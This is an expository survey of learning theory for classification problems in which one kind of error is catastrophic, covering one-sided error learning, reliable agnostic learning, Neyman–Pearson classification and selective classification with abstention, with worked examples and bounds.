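# Learning when only one kind of error is catastrophic: one-sided, reliable, selective and Neyman–Pearson classification

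## Which errors count as catastrophic, and what can a learner promise about them?

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes, and most of the theory behind it aims to minimize the number of mistakes. That aim suits problems in which all mistakes are about equally bad. But suppose a program decides which operating conditions a chemical reactor may run under. Rejecting safe conditions loses the plant some output, while approving conditions that rupture the vessel may kill people. Anyone who relies on such a program wants a guarantee specifically about approving unsafe conditions, which a low overall error count doesn't provide.

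Computer scientists and statisticians have built several models of learning for problems like this, but they use conflicting terms. Here, "positive" means "safe", whereas a positive medical test is usually bad news. A false positive is an unsafe case that the rule labels safe, and it is the catastrophic error. A false negative is a safe case that the rule labels unsafe, which is undesirable but tolerable. The approval rate is the share of safe cases that the rule labels safe.

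The user has to choose which error to treat as catastrophic, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, point out that the two class labels are arbitrary, and they use "type I error" for whichever mistake the user most wants to avoid. In cancer diagnosis, that is telling a patient with cancer that she is healthy. The type II error, telling a healthy patient that she has cancer, leads to extra tests and worry. In spam filtering, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour's *Reliable Agnostic Learning* treats marking a genuine email as spam as the catastrophic error, so the "safe" messages are the ones that can safely be thrown away.

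### What a learner starts from

A learner is an algorithm that takes in examples and returns a rule. Its designer also fixes a hypothesis class, a set of rules that either contains the true rule or serves as the benchmark for the learner's result. In the reactor example, suppose the safe temperatures form a single interval with unknown endpoints, so the hypothesis class is the set of all intervals. Suppose also that runs at 64, 71 and 77 degrees were safe, and runs at 52 and 85 were unsafe. Every interval that fits these five results contains everything from 64 to 77, but some also include 80 and others don't.

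A learner that weighs both errors equally might put the upper boundary at 81, halfway across the gap, but one that must avoid any false positive has to stop at 77. The closure algorithm does this by approving only the temperatures that every rule that fits the data approves, so it will reject some acceptable temperatures.

The usual standard for a learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Diochnos (2026) states in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the learner should return a rule whose error probability is less than ε above the lowest that any rule in the class achieves. The user picks the small numbers ε and δ. PAC learning adds the two kinds of error together, so a rule can meet the standard even if all its mistakes are false positives.

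How many examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension two because they can label any two distinct temperatures in all four ways, but no interval labels three temperatures safe, unsafe, safe in ascending order. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classical result.

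A learner can promise more when its class contains a perfect rule. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes this realizable setting, in which an unknown target rule in the class determines every label. In the agnostic setting, the learner has no such assurance and aims only to nearly match the best rule in the class.

The reactor problem could stop being realizable in two ways. A side reaction might make a narrow band around 70 degrees dangerous, so no single interval is right. Or the same temperature might be safe one day and unsafe the next because of an unrecorded difference in pressure, so no rule based on temperature is right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists these problems separately, as model misspecification and irreducible noise, among the reasons that classifiers allowed to abstain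 fall short of the ideal. A richer class of rules can fix only the misspecification.

### Four promises

A rule that approves nothing never makes a false positive, so any guarantee about the catastrophic error needs a second guarantee about how much the rule still approves. The models differ in both guarantees.

The strictest guarantee is no false positives. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, one of the founding papers of computational learning theory, asked for a learned rule that "never says yes when it should not". The rule may still miss a small fraction of the safe cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The ban on false positives covers every possible case, however rare, because the set-up has no distribution over unsafe cases from which to define a false-positive rate. The learner receives only safe examples, and in some versions it may also ask an oracle, such as a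 human expert, whether a particular case is safe. Valiant noted that allowing errors on both sides would require adding a distribution over unsafe cases.

Hanneke and colleagues point out that researchers usually credit this paper with PAC learning, but its model is different and more demanding. PAC learners see both safe and unsafe examples and may make both kinds of error.

Valiant's definition allows the whole guarantee to fail with a small probability, in case the sample is unlucky. El-Yaniv and Wiener's "perfect learning" does not. It requires zero error with certainty, in both directions, which the classifier achieves by abstaining (answering "don't know") on some cases. The companion clause then concerns coverage, the share of all cases on which the classifier gives an answer. Both models assume the realizable setting, so a user who cannot vouch for that assumption cannot rely on either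 guarantee.

Reliable agnostic learning does not assume that some rule in the class is always correct. Kalai and colleagues call a classifier positive-reliable if it has no false positives under the distribution in question. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner must return a rule whose false-positive probability is at most ε and whose false-negative probability is within ε of the best that any positive-reliable rule in the class achieves. If the class contains the rule that rejects everything, there is always at least one positive-reliable rule to compare with, though it may be useless.

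In Neyman–Pearson classification, the user instead sets a level α, and the learner looks for the rule with the fewest false negatives among those whose false-positive rate, the share of unsafe cases they approve, is at most α. The approach applies Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing to learned rules. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, explain that the true error rates cannot be observed, so a learner with a finite sample can at best meet the limit with high probability. The learner therefore promises that the false-positive rate is at most α, except with a small probability δ. Rigollet and Tong also criticize earlier methods for keeping the rate only below α plus some slack, which lets it exceed the user's limit.

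The umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues, which works with any method that scores cases, sets both α and δ to 5% by default. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the algorithm but sets both to 10%. An α of 5% means that up to one unsafe case in twenty may get through even when training goes well, and a δ of 5% means that up to one training run in twenty may produce a rule that breaks that limit. A user trains once and then keeps the rule, perhaps for years. If the rule breaks the limit, every later decision suffers, and the user can't tell from the rule itself.

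The last approach, cost-sensitive learning, assigns one weight to each false positive and another to each false negative, then picks the rule with the lowest expected weighted error. It sets no limit on the number of unsafe cases that get through, and Tong and colleagues object to it for that reason. Kalai and colleagues observe that an infinite weight on false positives would in principle reproduce positive reliability.

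### A probability or a rate

"The false positives are below 0.1%" can mean two things. It may refer to the joint probability, the chance that a random case is both unsafe and labelled safe. Or it may refer to the false-positive rate, the share of unsafe cases that the rule labels safe. One is the other multiplied by how common unsafe cases are:

joint false-positive probability = share of unsafe cases × false-positive rate.

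If 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, a program that approves every case has a joint false-positive probability of 0.1%. It therefore meets a joint bound of 0.1%, even though its false-positive rate is 100%.

Tong and colleagues apply their method to records from the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations precede the onset of a killing. A forecaster who always predicted no killing would be wrong less than 1% of the time but would miss all 60.

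Reliable learning uses the joint form and Neyman–Pearson classification uses the conditional one. The papers' similar terms obscure this difference. Kalai and colleagues define the "rate of false positives" as the joint probability, while Tong and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the conditional probability. If unsafe cases occur with nonzero probability, one quantity is zero exactly when the other is, so the distinction matters only when a model allows a nonzero ε.

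To turn a joint bound into a false-positive rate of at most 5% when 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, a user has to set ε to 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.005%. This works only if the user knows that at least 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe. The smaller ε also requires more data and computing time, which the definition of reliable learning allows to grow polynomially in 1/ε.

The conditional rate better measures whether a rule can tell unsafe cases from safe ones, and it is what most people mean when they ask for a safe classifier. The joint form gives the expected number of disasters per thousand decisions, which the conditional rate alone does not. It is also easier to certify when disasters are rare, because a learner can estimate a false-positive rate only from unsafe examples. The Early Warning Project, for example, has 60 of them from over 50 years.

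### A score that cannot separate the classes

Tong and colleagues simulate a second example that, unlike the interval example, has no perfect rule in its class. Each case has a numerical score. Among unsafe cases, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Among safe cases, it follows N(2,1), the same curve shifted two units to the right. High scores suggest safety, but the curves overlap heavily between 0 and 2. A rule approves a case when its score exceeds a threshold.

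Thresholds on the score are the right rules to consider here. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule for a given limit on the false-positive rate ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation among safe cases divided by its probability among unsafe ones. For these two curves, the ratio at score x is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by the score.

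The rule that makes the fewest errors in total approves a case when the likelihood ratio exceeds the share of unsafe cases divided by the share of safe ones, so its threshold changes with the mix of cases. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) works out the thresholds and false-positive rates for the 5% limit and for mixes in which half or a third of the cases are unsafe. The row for 1 in 1,000 and the approval rates follow from the same formulas.

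| Rule | Share of unsafe cases | Threshold | False-positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest total errors | 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% |
| Fewest total errors | 1 in 3 | 0.65 | 25.7% | 91% |
| Fewest total errors | 1 in 1,000 | −2.45 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Rate limit of 5% | any | 1.65 | 5% | 64% |

When 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, the most accurate rule possible approves nearly all the unsafe cases. Rejecting more of them would mean rejecting a larger number of safe ones, and accuracy weights both errors equally. The threshold for approving at most 5% of unsafe cases stays at 1.65 whatever the mix, because its definition doesn't depend on how common each class is. Meeting that limit means rejecting about 36% of the safe cases.

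Xia and colleagues had the same problem with posts from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. They wanted to find posts about real strikes, which censors delete, and they feared discarding such a post as irrelevant. Only 774 of their 4,579 hand-labelled posts concerned strikes. Five standard methods discarded between 67% and 100% of those. The Neyman–Pearson versions of the same methods, with a 20% limit on this error, discarded between 15% and 20%. This is one data set from a single province, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the choice of method.

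Weighting the two kinds of error differently also shifts the threshold, because it multiplies the ratio of the class shares by the ratio of the weights. However much weight false positives get, the threshold stays finite, and some unsafe cases still score above it because a normal curve never reaches zero. In this example, only the rule that approves nothing has no false positives.

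## Can a learner avoid the catastrophic error entirely?

In the example with two overlapping normal curves, no perfect rule exists, and only a rule that approves nothing has no false positives. In the realizable setting, where the class contains a perfect rule, a learner can guarantee no false positives and still approve most safe cases for some classes.

In 1987 B. K. Natarajan studied what Valiant's learner can do without an oracle that answers questions about particular cases. The learner must still approve no unsafe case and miss at most a small share ε of the safe ones, except with a small probability δ. Researchers call this learning with one-sided error.

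### The closure algorithm

Without an oracle, the learner has a list of safe cases and a guarantee that some rule in its class is correct. The closure algorithm uses these to build a decision rule in three steps.

1. Draw n safe examples.
2. Collect the version space, which is every rule in the class that labels all n examples safe.
3. Approve a case if every rule in the version space labels it safe, and reject it otherwise.

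The cases that pass step 3 form the closure of the sample, and all of them are safe. The correct rule labels all the examples safe, so it belongs to the version space. Every rule in the version space labels the cases in the closure safe, so the correct rule does too.

The proof doesn't rely on probability, so it holds for any number of examples, even if they were chosen in a biased way. It does require every example to be safe and the class to contain the correct rule. If someone logs even one unsafe run as safe, the proof no longer applies.

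A learner that must never make a false positive can't approve any case outside the closure. For each such case, some rule in the version space labels it unsafe. If that rule were the correct one, the learner could have seen the same examples, so its data can't rule out that the case is unsafe. Hanneke and colleagues note that the early characterizations of learning without an oracle rest on this observation. The closure algorithm rejects both unsafe and undecided cases, whereas a classifier that may abstain can tell the user which are which.

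### What the caution costs

In the reactor example, the closure of the safe runs at 64, 71 and 77 degrees is the range from 64 to 77. For intervals in general, the closure is the range from the smallest safe example to the largest.

After n safe runs, this rule misses a share 2/(n + 1) of safe cases on average. Suppose we draw one more safe run. The rule rejects it only if it is hotter or colder than all the others. Each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the hottest, and equally likely to be the coldest, so the probability of rejection is 2/(n + 1). The rule therefore misses an average of half the safe cases with the three runs in the example, 2% with 99 runs and 1% with 199. The formula holds for any continuous distribution of safe temperatures, and ties between runs can only lower the figure.

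A particular sample can be worse than average. The probability that the range misses more than a share ε of the safe cases is

(1 − ε)ⁿ + nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 99 runs there is about a 3.9% chance of missing more than 5% of the safe cases. A user who wants to be 95% sure of missing at most 5% needs at least 93 runs. A bad sample makes the rule miss more safe cases, which is the tolerable error, but never makes it unsafe.

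More complicated rules need more data. Suppose the reactor's safe region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each of d measurements. The closure is then the smallest box around the safe runs, and it rejects a new run only if that run is lower or higher than all of them on at least one measurement. The expected miss is at most 2d/(n + 1). With ten measurements, that bound is 20% for 99 runs and 2% for 999.

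The same method works for checklists. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each case, and a case is safe if it meets every condition on some unknown list, such as "valve A is open" and "pump 3 is off". There are 40 possible conditions. The learner starts with all 40 and strikes out each one that a safe example violates. Safe examples never violate the true conditions, so those stay on the list, and the final list is at least as strict as the real one. A new safe case fails the list only if it violates a condition that all n earlier examples satisfied. The same counting argument shows that the expected miss rate is at most 20/(n + 1) once there are two or more examples.

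The missed cases matter less when people can improve in response to the rule. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, consider a hiring test in which everyone who scores above some unknown threshold can do the job, and anyone can raise their score by a small amount r through study. If the learned cutoff is above the true threshold by no more than r, everyone who passes is qualified, and every qualified applicant can pass, studying first if necessary. If the cutoff is even slightly too low, applicants could raise their scores enough to pass and still be unable to do the job. In experiments on three real data sets and one synthetic one, cautious classifiers often made more errors at first, but their errors fell quickly once the rejected cases could improve.

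### Which classes a learner can handle

The closure algorithm never approves an unsafe case, whatever the concept class, but it may approve too few safe ones. In ordinary PAC learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a class can be learned. The closure algorithm outputs an intersection of many rules, so its success depends instead on how flexible those intersections are.

If the learner may output any rule, it can learn a class with one-sided error exactly when the set of all finite intersections of rules in the class has finite VC dimension. A finite dimension ensures that an intersection containing a large sample of safe cases also contains most future safe cases. If the dimension is infinite, the closure of the sample (the intersection of all rules in the class that contain it) can contain almost nothing else.

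An equivalent test, which is easier to apply, uses the one-centred star number. This is the size of the largest set of points such that one rule in the class approves all of them and, for each point, another rule rejects it but approves the rest. For intervals it is two, because no interval approves the hottest and coldest of three temperatures while rejecting the middle one. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for a class with one-centred star number s, a constant multiple of (s·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε safe examples is enough.

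The test shows how a sensible change to the reactor model can stop the learner from approving anything new. Because of the possible side reaction around 70 degrees, a careful engineer might allow for two safe intervals instead of one. The larger class is more likely to contain a correct rule, but its star number is infinite, because a rule with two intervals can approve any number of temperatures while leaving out any single one. After safe runs at 64, 71 and 77, the closure contains only those three temperatures. Attias and colleagues call the two-interval class arguably the simplest one that is not intersection-closed, meaning that the intersection of two of its rules can fall outside the class.

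Unsafe examples can help with a particular data set. If the engineer also knows that 70 degrees is dangerous, the gap between the two intervals must lie there, and the closure grows to include everything from 71 to 77. But the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of cases, including those that never produce an unsafe one. So a learner that can learn a class from labelled examples of both kinds must also be able to learn it from safe examples alone.

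Sometimes the learner must choose a rule from the class itself, as it might if a control panel accepts only a minimum and a maximum temperature. Theorists call a learner with this restriction proper, and one that may output any rule improper. In ordinary PAC learning the restriction doesn't change which classes are learnable, but here it does. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, by Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three cases, 0, 1 and 2, and two rules. One rule approves 0 and 1, and the other approves 0 and 2. A learner that has seen only that 0 is safe should approve only 0. Neither rule does that, so a proper learner has to approve 1 or 2 without knowing whether it is safe.

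Natarajan identified the extra condition that a proper learner needs, which Sharma and Sun (2025) describe in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*. A class is minimally consistent if, for every finite set of labelled examples that some rule in the class fits, the class contains a rule that fits the examples and approves only cases that every other fitting rule also approves. A proper learner can learn a class with one-sided error exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and is minimally consistent.

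When the condition holds, the learner outputs the least rule that fits the examples, which approves only cases that every other fitting rule also approves. When it fails, there is some set of examples for which every fitting rule approves a case that another fitting rule rejects, and the learner can't know which of the two is correct. Outputting a rule that doesn't fit doesn't help either, because the distribution might consist of just those examples. Every intersection-closed class meets the condition, including boxes and checklists, but the two rules over three cases do not.

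### Two simple classes that fail

The first failure involves halfspaces. When two measurements describe each case, a halfspace is a rule that approves everything on one side of a straight line in the plane. These rules have VC dimension three, so they are easy to learn when both errors count equally.

The closure of a sample of safe points is the polygon that a rubber band around them would form, because a line can separate any point outside it from the sample. If the safe cases that occur lie evenly around a circle, well inside the safe region, every new case falls outside the polygon whose corners are the earlier examples. The closure algorithm therefore rejects every new case. More data doesn't help, and no other learner without an oracle can do better.

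This failure depends on an unfavorable distribution. By the same counting argument as for intervals, the expected miss is the expected number of corners among n + 1 points, divided by n + 1. Every point on a circle is a corner, but if the safe cases fill a square, only a few are, and the polygon soon covers nearly all of the square. The guarantee fails because it has to hold for every distribution, including the circle. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) describe the classical results as largely negative, since almost no interesting classes are learnable, and show that samples from a suitable reference distribution can make more classes learnable.

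The second failure is harder to overcome. Suppose at most one bottle in a warehouse is poisoned, and the class contains the rule that every bottle is safe and, for each bottle, the rule that only that one is unsafe. This class has VC dimension one, because no rule rejects two bottles. But the closure of any sample contains only the sampled bottles, since any other bottle might be the poisoned one.

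Here an oracle doesn't help either. Hanneke and colleagues prove this by hiding the poisoned bottle at random among N bottles and giving the learner M safe examples and M questions. Unless a question happens to hit the poisoned bottle, every answer is "safe", so the learner ends up with the same rule wherever the poison is. To miss at most a share ε of the safe bottles, it can reject only about εN bottles, and the poisoned one has to be among them. Its chance of success is therefore at most

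(M + ε(N − 1) + 1)/(N − M).

With a million bottles, 1,000 examples, 1,000 questions and ε at 10%, the chance is about 10%. An ordinary PAC learner can approve every bottle and almost never be wrong, but a learner that must not approve the poisoned bottle has to test nearly all of them.

### What an oracle adds

Questions help when the answer about one case gives information about others. Hanneke and colleagues give an example that fits the warehouse. Suppose there is a row of 1,024 bottles, exactly one of them poisoned, and a second row of 1,024 cases that are unsafe before the poisoned bottle's position and safe from that position on. Asking about the middle of the second row tells the learner which half of the first row contains the poison, and ten such questions locate it. Without questions, a learner that sees only safe examples from the first row may never find it. The oracle therefore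 changes which classes are learnable, which they say is rare. In most models, questions only reduce the amount of data or computing time needed.

Hanneke and colleagues' main result characterizes exactly which classes are learnable in Valiant's original model, where d yes-or-no features describe each case and the number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially with d. A class is learnable exactly when, for every set of safe examples, however large, there is a series of questions such that every rule consistent with the answers labels all the examples safe. Each question may depend on the earlier answers, and the number of questions must be at most polynomial in d. They call this an adaptive-query compression scheme, because a few questions and answers stand in for the whole sample.

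If such a series exists, the learner draws a sample, asks the questions and approves a case when every rule consistent with the answers labels it safe. The correct rule is consistent with the answers, so there are no false positives. The learner also approves most safe cases, because short series of questions and answers can produce only a limited number of different outputs. In the original warehouse, no short series exists, because certifying that a full set of bottles is safe takes a question about every bottle.

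This theorem covers the number of examples and questions the learner uses but not its computing time, and it allows the learner to output any rule. Valiant required a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a rule from the class. The theorem applies only to finite sets of cases, and Hanneke and colleagues leave infinite sets as an open problem.

Halfspaces become learnable on the infinite plane once the learner can query an oracle. The learner starts with the polygon around its safe examples. At each corner, it extends the two sides that meet there and closes off the wedge with a third line, which gives a triangle containing the whole polygon. For each triangle, it asks the oracle whether the three corners are safe. If they are, the whole triangle is safe, because the safe side of a straight line contains the segment between any two of its points.

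At least one of these triangles always passes. If the true boundary slides towards the polygon without rotating, it first touches the polygon at a corner. The wedge at that corner opens away from the boundary, so the learner can close it off inside the safe region. With m examples, the search takes at most 3m questions. Triangles have a small VC dimension, so a triangle that contains a large sample of safe cases contains most of the rest. This holds even for the circle, where the polygon rejects every new case.

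A similar method works with any number of measurements, though the known algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time. The oracle must also answer questions about any point. If the cases are lists of yes-or-no features and the learner can ask only about such lists, halfspaces are not learnable even with an oracle, because for each list there is a halfspace that rejects only that one, as in the warehouse problem.

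An oracle may be hard to find in the settings that call for one-sided error, because some of the triangles' corners will be unsafe points. A human expert or a simulator can label those points harmlessly, but an engineer who can only label them by running the reactor can't use this method.

### A weaker promise with a similar name

Learning from safe examples alone has a second version, called positive-only learning. The learner still sees only safe cases, but its error is the probability that its rule mislabels a random case from the full distribution, in either direction. Some false positives are therefore acceptable if they are unlikely to come up. Papers don't always distinguish the two versions. Lee and colleagues, for instance, credit Natarajan with the model that counts both kinds of error, but add in a footnote that his characterization required zero false positives.

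The weaker guarantee is no easier for improper learners to achieve. Ben-David and colleagues recall the classical result that the condition is again that the intersections have finite VC dimension. A learner that never sees an unsafe case can't tell which cases outside the closure are unsafe, and the distribution may put much of its weight on those cases. Halfspaces in the plane therefore still fail to meet this condition.

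Natarajan conjectured that his condition for proper learners would also carry over. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with a class of rules on the positive integers. One rule approves only 1, another approves only 2, and each of the others approves 1, 2 and one further number i ≥ 3. Suppose the sample contains many 1s and 2s and no other numbers. The correct rule must have the form {1, 2, i}, but nothing in the data indicates i. The closure is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. A proper learner must therefore either approve only one of the two numbers and miss all the safe cases at the other, or guess i and risk a false positive.

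The learner of Ben-David and colleagues picks a number i at random from a long list and approves it. If the list has 1,000 numbers, each unsafe number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being approved, so the expected probability of a false positive is at most 0.1%, whatever the distribution. This meets the definition of positive-only learning, but the learner will almost certainly approve an unsafe number. It limits only the chance that this number turns up, so anyone who can read the rule and choose the next case can exploit the error.

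The general condition for this trick to work is what Ben-David and colleagues call uniform exterior separability. For every η above zero there must be a number M such that, for any sample, the learner can list M rules that fit the sample, and at most a fraction η of those rules approve any given case outside the closure. A rule picked at random from the list then approves any given unsafe case with probability at most η. Proper positive-only learning is possible if and only if the class meets this condition and has finite VC dimension.

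Ben-David and colleagues also consider stable learners, which keep their rule unchanged when new safe examples agree with it. For these learners, the class must contain the closure of every sample, so they can output the closure itself, which has no false positives.

Positive-only learning also needs a distribution over unsafe cases, which some problems lack. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of text generation, where a language model trains mostly on valid text and there is no natural distribution over invalid text. They treat a hallucination (a fluent but false or invalid output) as a false positive and argue that avoiding hallucinations requires one-sided error. On this view, a generator that never hallucinates has to rule out some valid sentences, just as the closure algorithm rules out some safe temperatures. This argument motivates the theory but is not a result about existing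 language models, whose training text contains many errors.

### Learning without random choices

A proper positive-only learner doesn't always need to pick i at random. With the class {1, 2, i}, it can use the number of 1s in its sample as i, since that number varies unpredictably from sample to sample. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for other classes, only a randomized learner works.

No general test can determine which classes need randomness. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class of VC dimension two that provably has a randomized learner. The standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC), if consistent, neither prove nor disprove that it also has a deterministic one.

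Their class has a very large set A of cases and an endless list of extra cases called markers. Each rule approves either a single case or all of A plus one marker. After seeing two different cases from A, the learner knows that the correct rule approves A plus some marker, but not which one. If it always guesses the same marker, that marker can be both unsafe and common under some distribution, so its guess has to vary with the sample.

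If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, a deterministic learner can do this. It matches each case with a different real number, splits the sample at a suitable fraction and chooses the marker based on how many examples fall below the split, which varies by chance. If A is vastly larger, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado implies that, for any deterministic learner and sample size, A has an infinite subset where the learner either always picks the same marker or always approves just a single case, given samples of distinct cases. There is then some distribution on which it fails. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra choose a size for A that is smaller than the set of real numbers in some mathematical universes that satisfy ZFC and too large for any deterministic learner in others.

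For any countable set of cases, such as all the inputs a computer could store, the same paper shows that a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, satisfies uniform exterior separability and contains the closure of each individual safe example. The problem doesn't arise for learners that must avoid false positives entirely, because neither the closure nor the least consistent rule involves a random choice.

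## How often must a learner decline to answer if it is never to be wrong?

In the reactor example, the closure algorithm rejects both 80 and 90 degrees, although some intervals that fit the data contain 80 and none contain 90. An operator would probably want to know the difference, since 80 degrees may be worth a trial in a small test vessel.

A classifier that may answer "don't know" can report it. The consistent selective strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener works as follows.

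1. Collect the version space, this time using the unsafe examples as well as the safe ones.
2. If every rule in the version space gives a new case the same label, output that label.
3. Otherwise, abstain.

With the five reactor runs, the learner answers "safe" from 64 to 77, "unsafe" up to 52 and from 85 upwards, and "don't know" in the two gaps. In the realizable setting it never errs, because the correct rule is in the version space, so whenever all the rules there agree, they agree with the correct one. The closure algorithm never approves an unsafe case for the same reason.

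If we change every "don't know" to "unsafe", we get the closure algorithm back. One-sided learning is therefore the same method with two of its three answers merged, which turns abstentions into false negatives.

El-Yaniv and Wiener wrote in 2010 that nobody had studied learning with guaranteed zero error before. But *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) credits the requirement to a 1988 paper by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan.

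The method works without listing the rules in the version space. To classify a new case, the classifier adds it to the examples with the label "safe" and checks whether any rule in the class still fits, then does the same with "unsafe". If some rule fits each time, the classifier abstains. For halfspaces (linear classifiers), each check tests whether a straight boundary can separate two sets of points, which fast algorithms can determine.

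### Why no other method can answer more often

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that any method that guarantees zero error with certainty, for every distribution and every correct rule in the class, answers no more often than this one. Suppose a rival method answers on some case x even though two rules that fit its sample, h₁ and h₂, label x differently, and suppose it gives h₁'s label.

Now suppose h₂ is correct and the only cases that ever occur are those in the sample and, very rarely, x. Both rules fit the sample, so its labels would be the same. A learner would draw exactly this sample with positive probability, and the rival would then give the same answer on x as before and be wrong. So a method that never errs can't answer on x. In the reactor example, a rival that approves 80 degrees errs if the safe interval ends at 78.

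The proof needs only a positive probability of drawing the bad sample, and that probability may be tiny. The theorem therefore depends on requiring certainty, and its proof does not apply to a method that is allowed to fail once in a million training runs.

Most abstaining classifiers instead decline whenever a confidence score is low, for example when a case lies close to the boundary between the classes. In the realizable setting, such a method can decline cases whose label the data already determine. El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest letting it decline only cases on which classifiers in the version space disagree. They report that this restriction improved the usual distance-based method for linear classifiers. It can't do harm, because every answer it adds is correct.

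### The cost for a single threshold

The disagreement region is the set of cases on which at least two rules in the version space disagree. The best possible coverage for a learner that is never wrong is one minus the probability of this region, so how often it must decline to answer depends on how quickly the region shrinks as training data grows.

In the simplest class, cases are numbers between 0 and 1, and a case is safe if it is at most some unknown threshold t. After n examples drawn uniformly, the disagreement region is the gap between the highest safe example and the lowest unsafe one. The gap starts at 0 if no example is safe and ends at 1 if none is unsafe.

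The part of the gap below t is longer than s only if all n examples miss a stretch of length s, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Adding this up over s from 0 to t gives an average length of (1 − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). The part above t has average length (1 − tⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1) by the same reasoning. The expected abstention rate is their sum:

(2 − tⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

With 99 examples this is about 2%, falling towards 1% when t is close to 0 or 1. The closure algorithm would approve nothing in the gap, so its only errors would be rejecting the safe cases there, about 1% of all cases.

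*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) shows that the counting argument used for closures also works here, for any distribution and any class. The expected abstention rate after n examples equals the expected fraction of n + 1 examples whose label the other n don't determine. For thresholds, only the labels of the highest safe example and the lowest unsafe one can be undetermined, so the rate is at most 2/(n + 1).

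### The star number

For other classes, the star number measures how many examples can be indispensable in this way. Hanneke and Yang (2014) introduced it in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* and defined it as the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a central rule and, for each case in the set, another rule that differs from the central one on that case and no other in the set.

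The one-centred star number also requires the central rule to approve every case in the set, so it is never larger than the star number and is sometimes much smaller.

| Class | One-centred star number | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite |
| Intervals at least a tenth as wide as the whole range | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| Straight lines in the plane | infinite | infinite |
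| At most one poisoned bottle among N | N | N |

If the star number is s, Hanneke proves that after n examples the classifier abstains on at most a share

(21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/n

of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The constants are generous. For thresholds with δ at 5%, the bound exceeds 100% at n = 99 and is about 1.1% at n = 10,000, where the true average is 0.02%. It is better as a guide to how abstention falls with more data than as a forecast of the rate.

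When the star number is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. Suppose k equally likely cases form a star and the central rule is correct. For any of these cases the learner hasn't seen, the rule that differs from the central one only on that case still fits every example, so the learner has to abstain. After n examples, it abstains on at least a share 1 − n/k of the cases, and k can be as large as we like.

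Suppose the safe cases form an interval. Once the learner has seen a safe example, at most four examples determine which cases it can answer. But while every example is unsafe, a very narrow safe interval might lie between any two of them, so the learner must abstain on every new case. If a share p of cases is safe, the expected abstention rate after n examples is at most 4/(n + 1) + (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. With 99 examples and p = 20%, that is about 4%. If only 1 case in 1,000 is safe, the same 99 examples most likely include no safe one, and the learner abstains on at least 90% of cases on average.

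On the same data, the closure algorithm rejects everything, which is right 99.9% of the time and never dangerous. The perfect selective classifier must guarantee its "unsafe" answers too, and that extra guarantee may be useless to a user who fears only false positives. If an engineer knows that the safe interval covers at least a tenth of the range, the star number falls to between 20 and 22 and the guarantee applies again.

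### Finite classes

For a class F with a finite number |F| of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The proof considers every set of rules that could be the version space. If the rules in a set disagree on more than a share ε of cases, then n random examples all miss those cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most 2^|F| such sets, and the logarithm of that number gives the term |F| ln 2. If there are fewer possible cases than rules, the number of cases can replace |F|.

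An ordinary learner that outputs any rule fitting its examples has an error of at most (ln |F| + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound grows much more slowly with the size of the class than the bound on the perfect classifier's abstention rate. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the ordinary learner errs on at most 0.1% of cases, while the perfect classifier may have to abstain on up to 7%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that a dependence on |F| is unavoidable in general. Their hard class resembles the poisoned-bottle problem, in that each rule singles out one case. An example that isn't the special case rules out at most one rule, so the learner has to see a large part of the cases one by one. With the same numbers as above, the classifier abstains on at least 1.2% of cases with probability at least 5% under some distribution. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about five or six.

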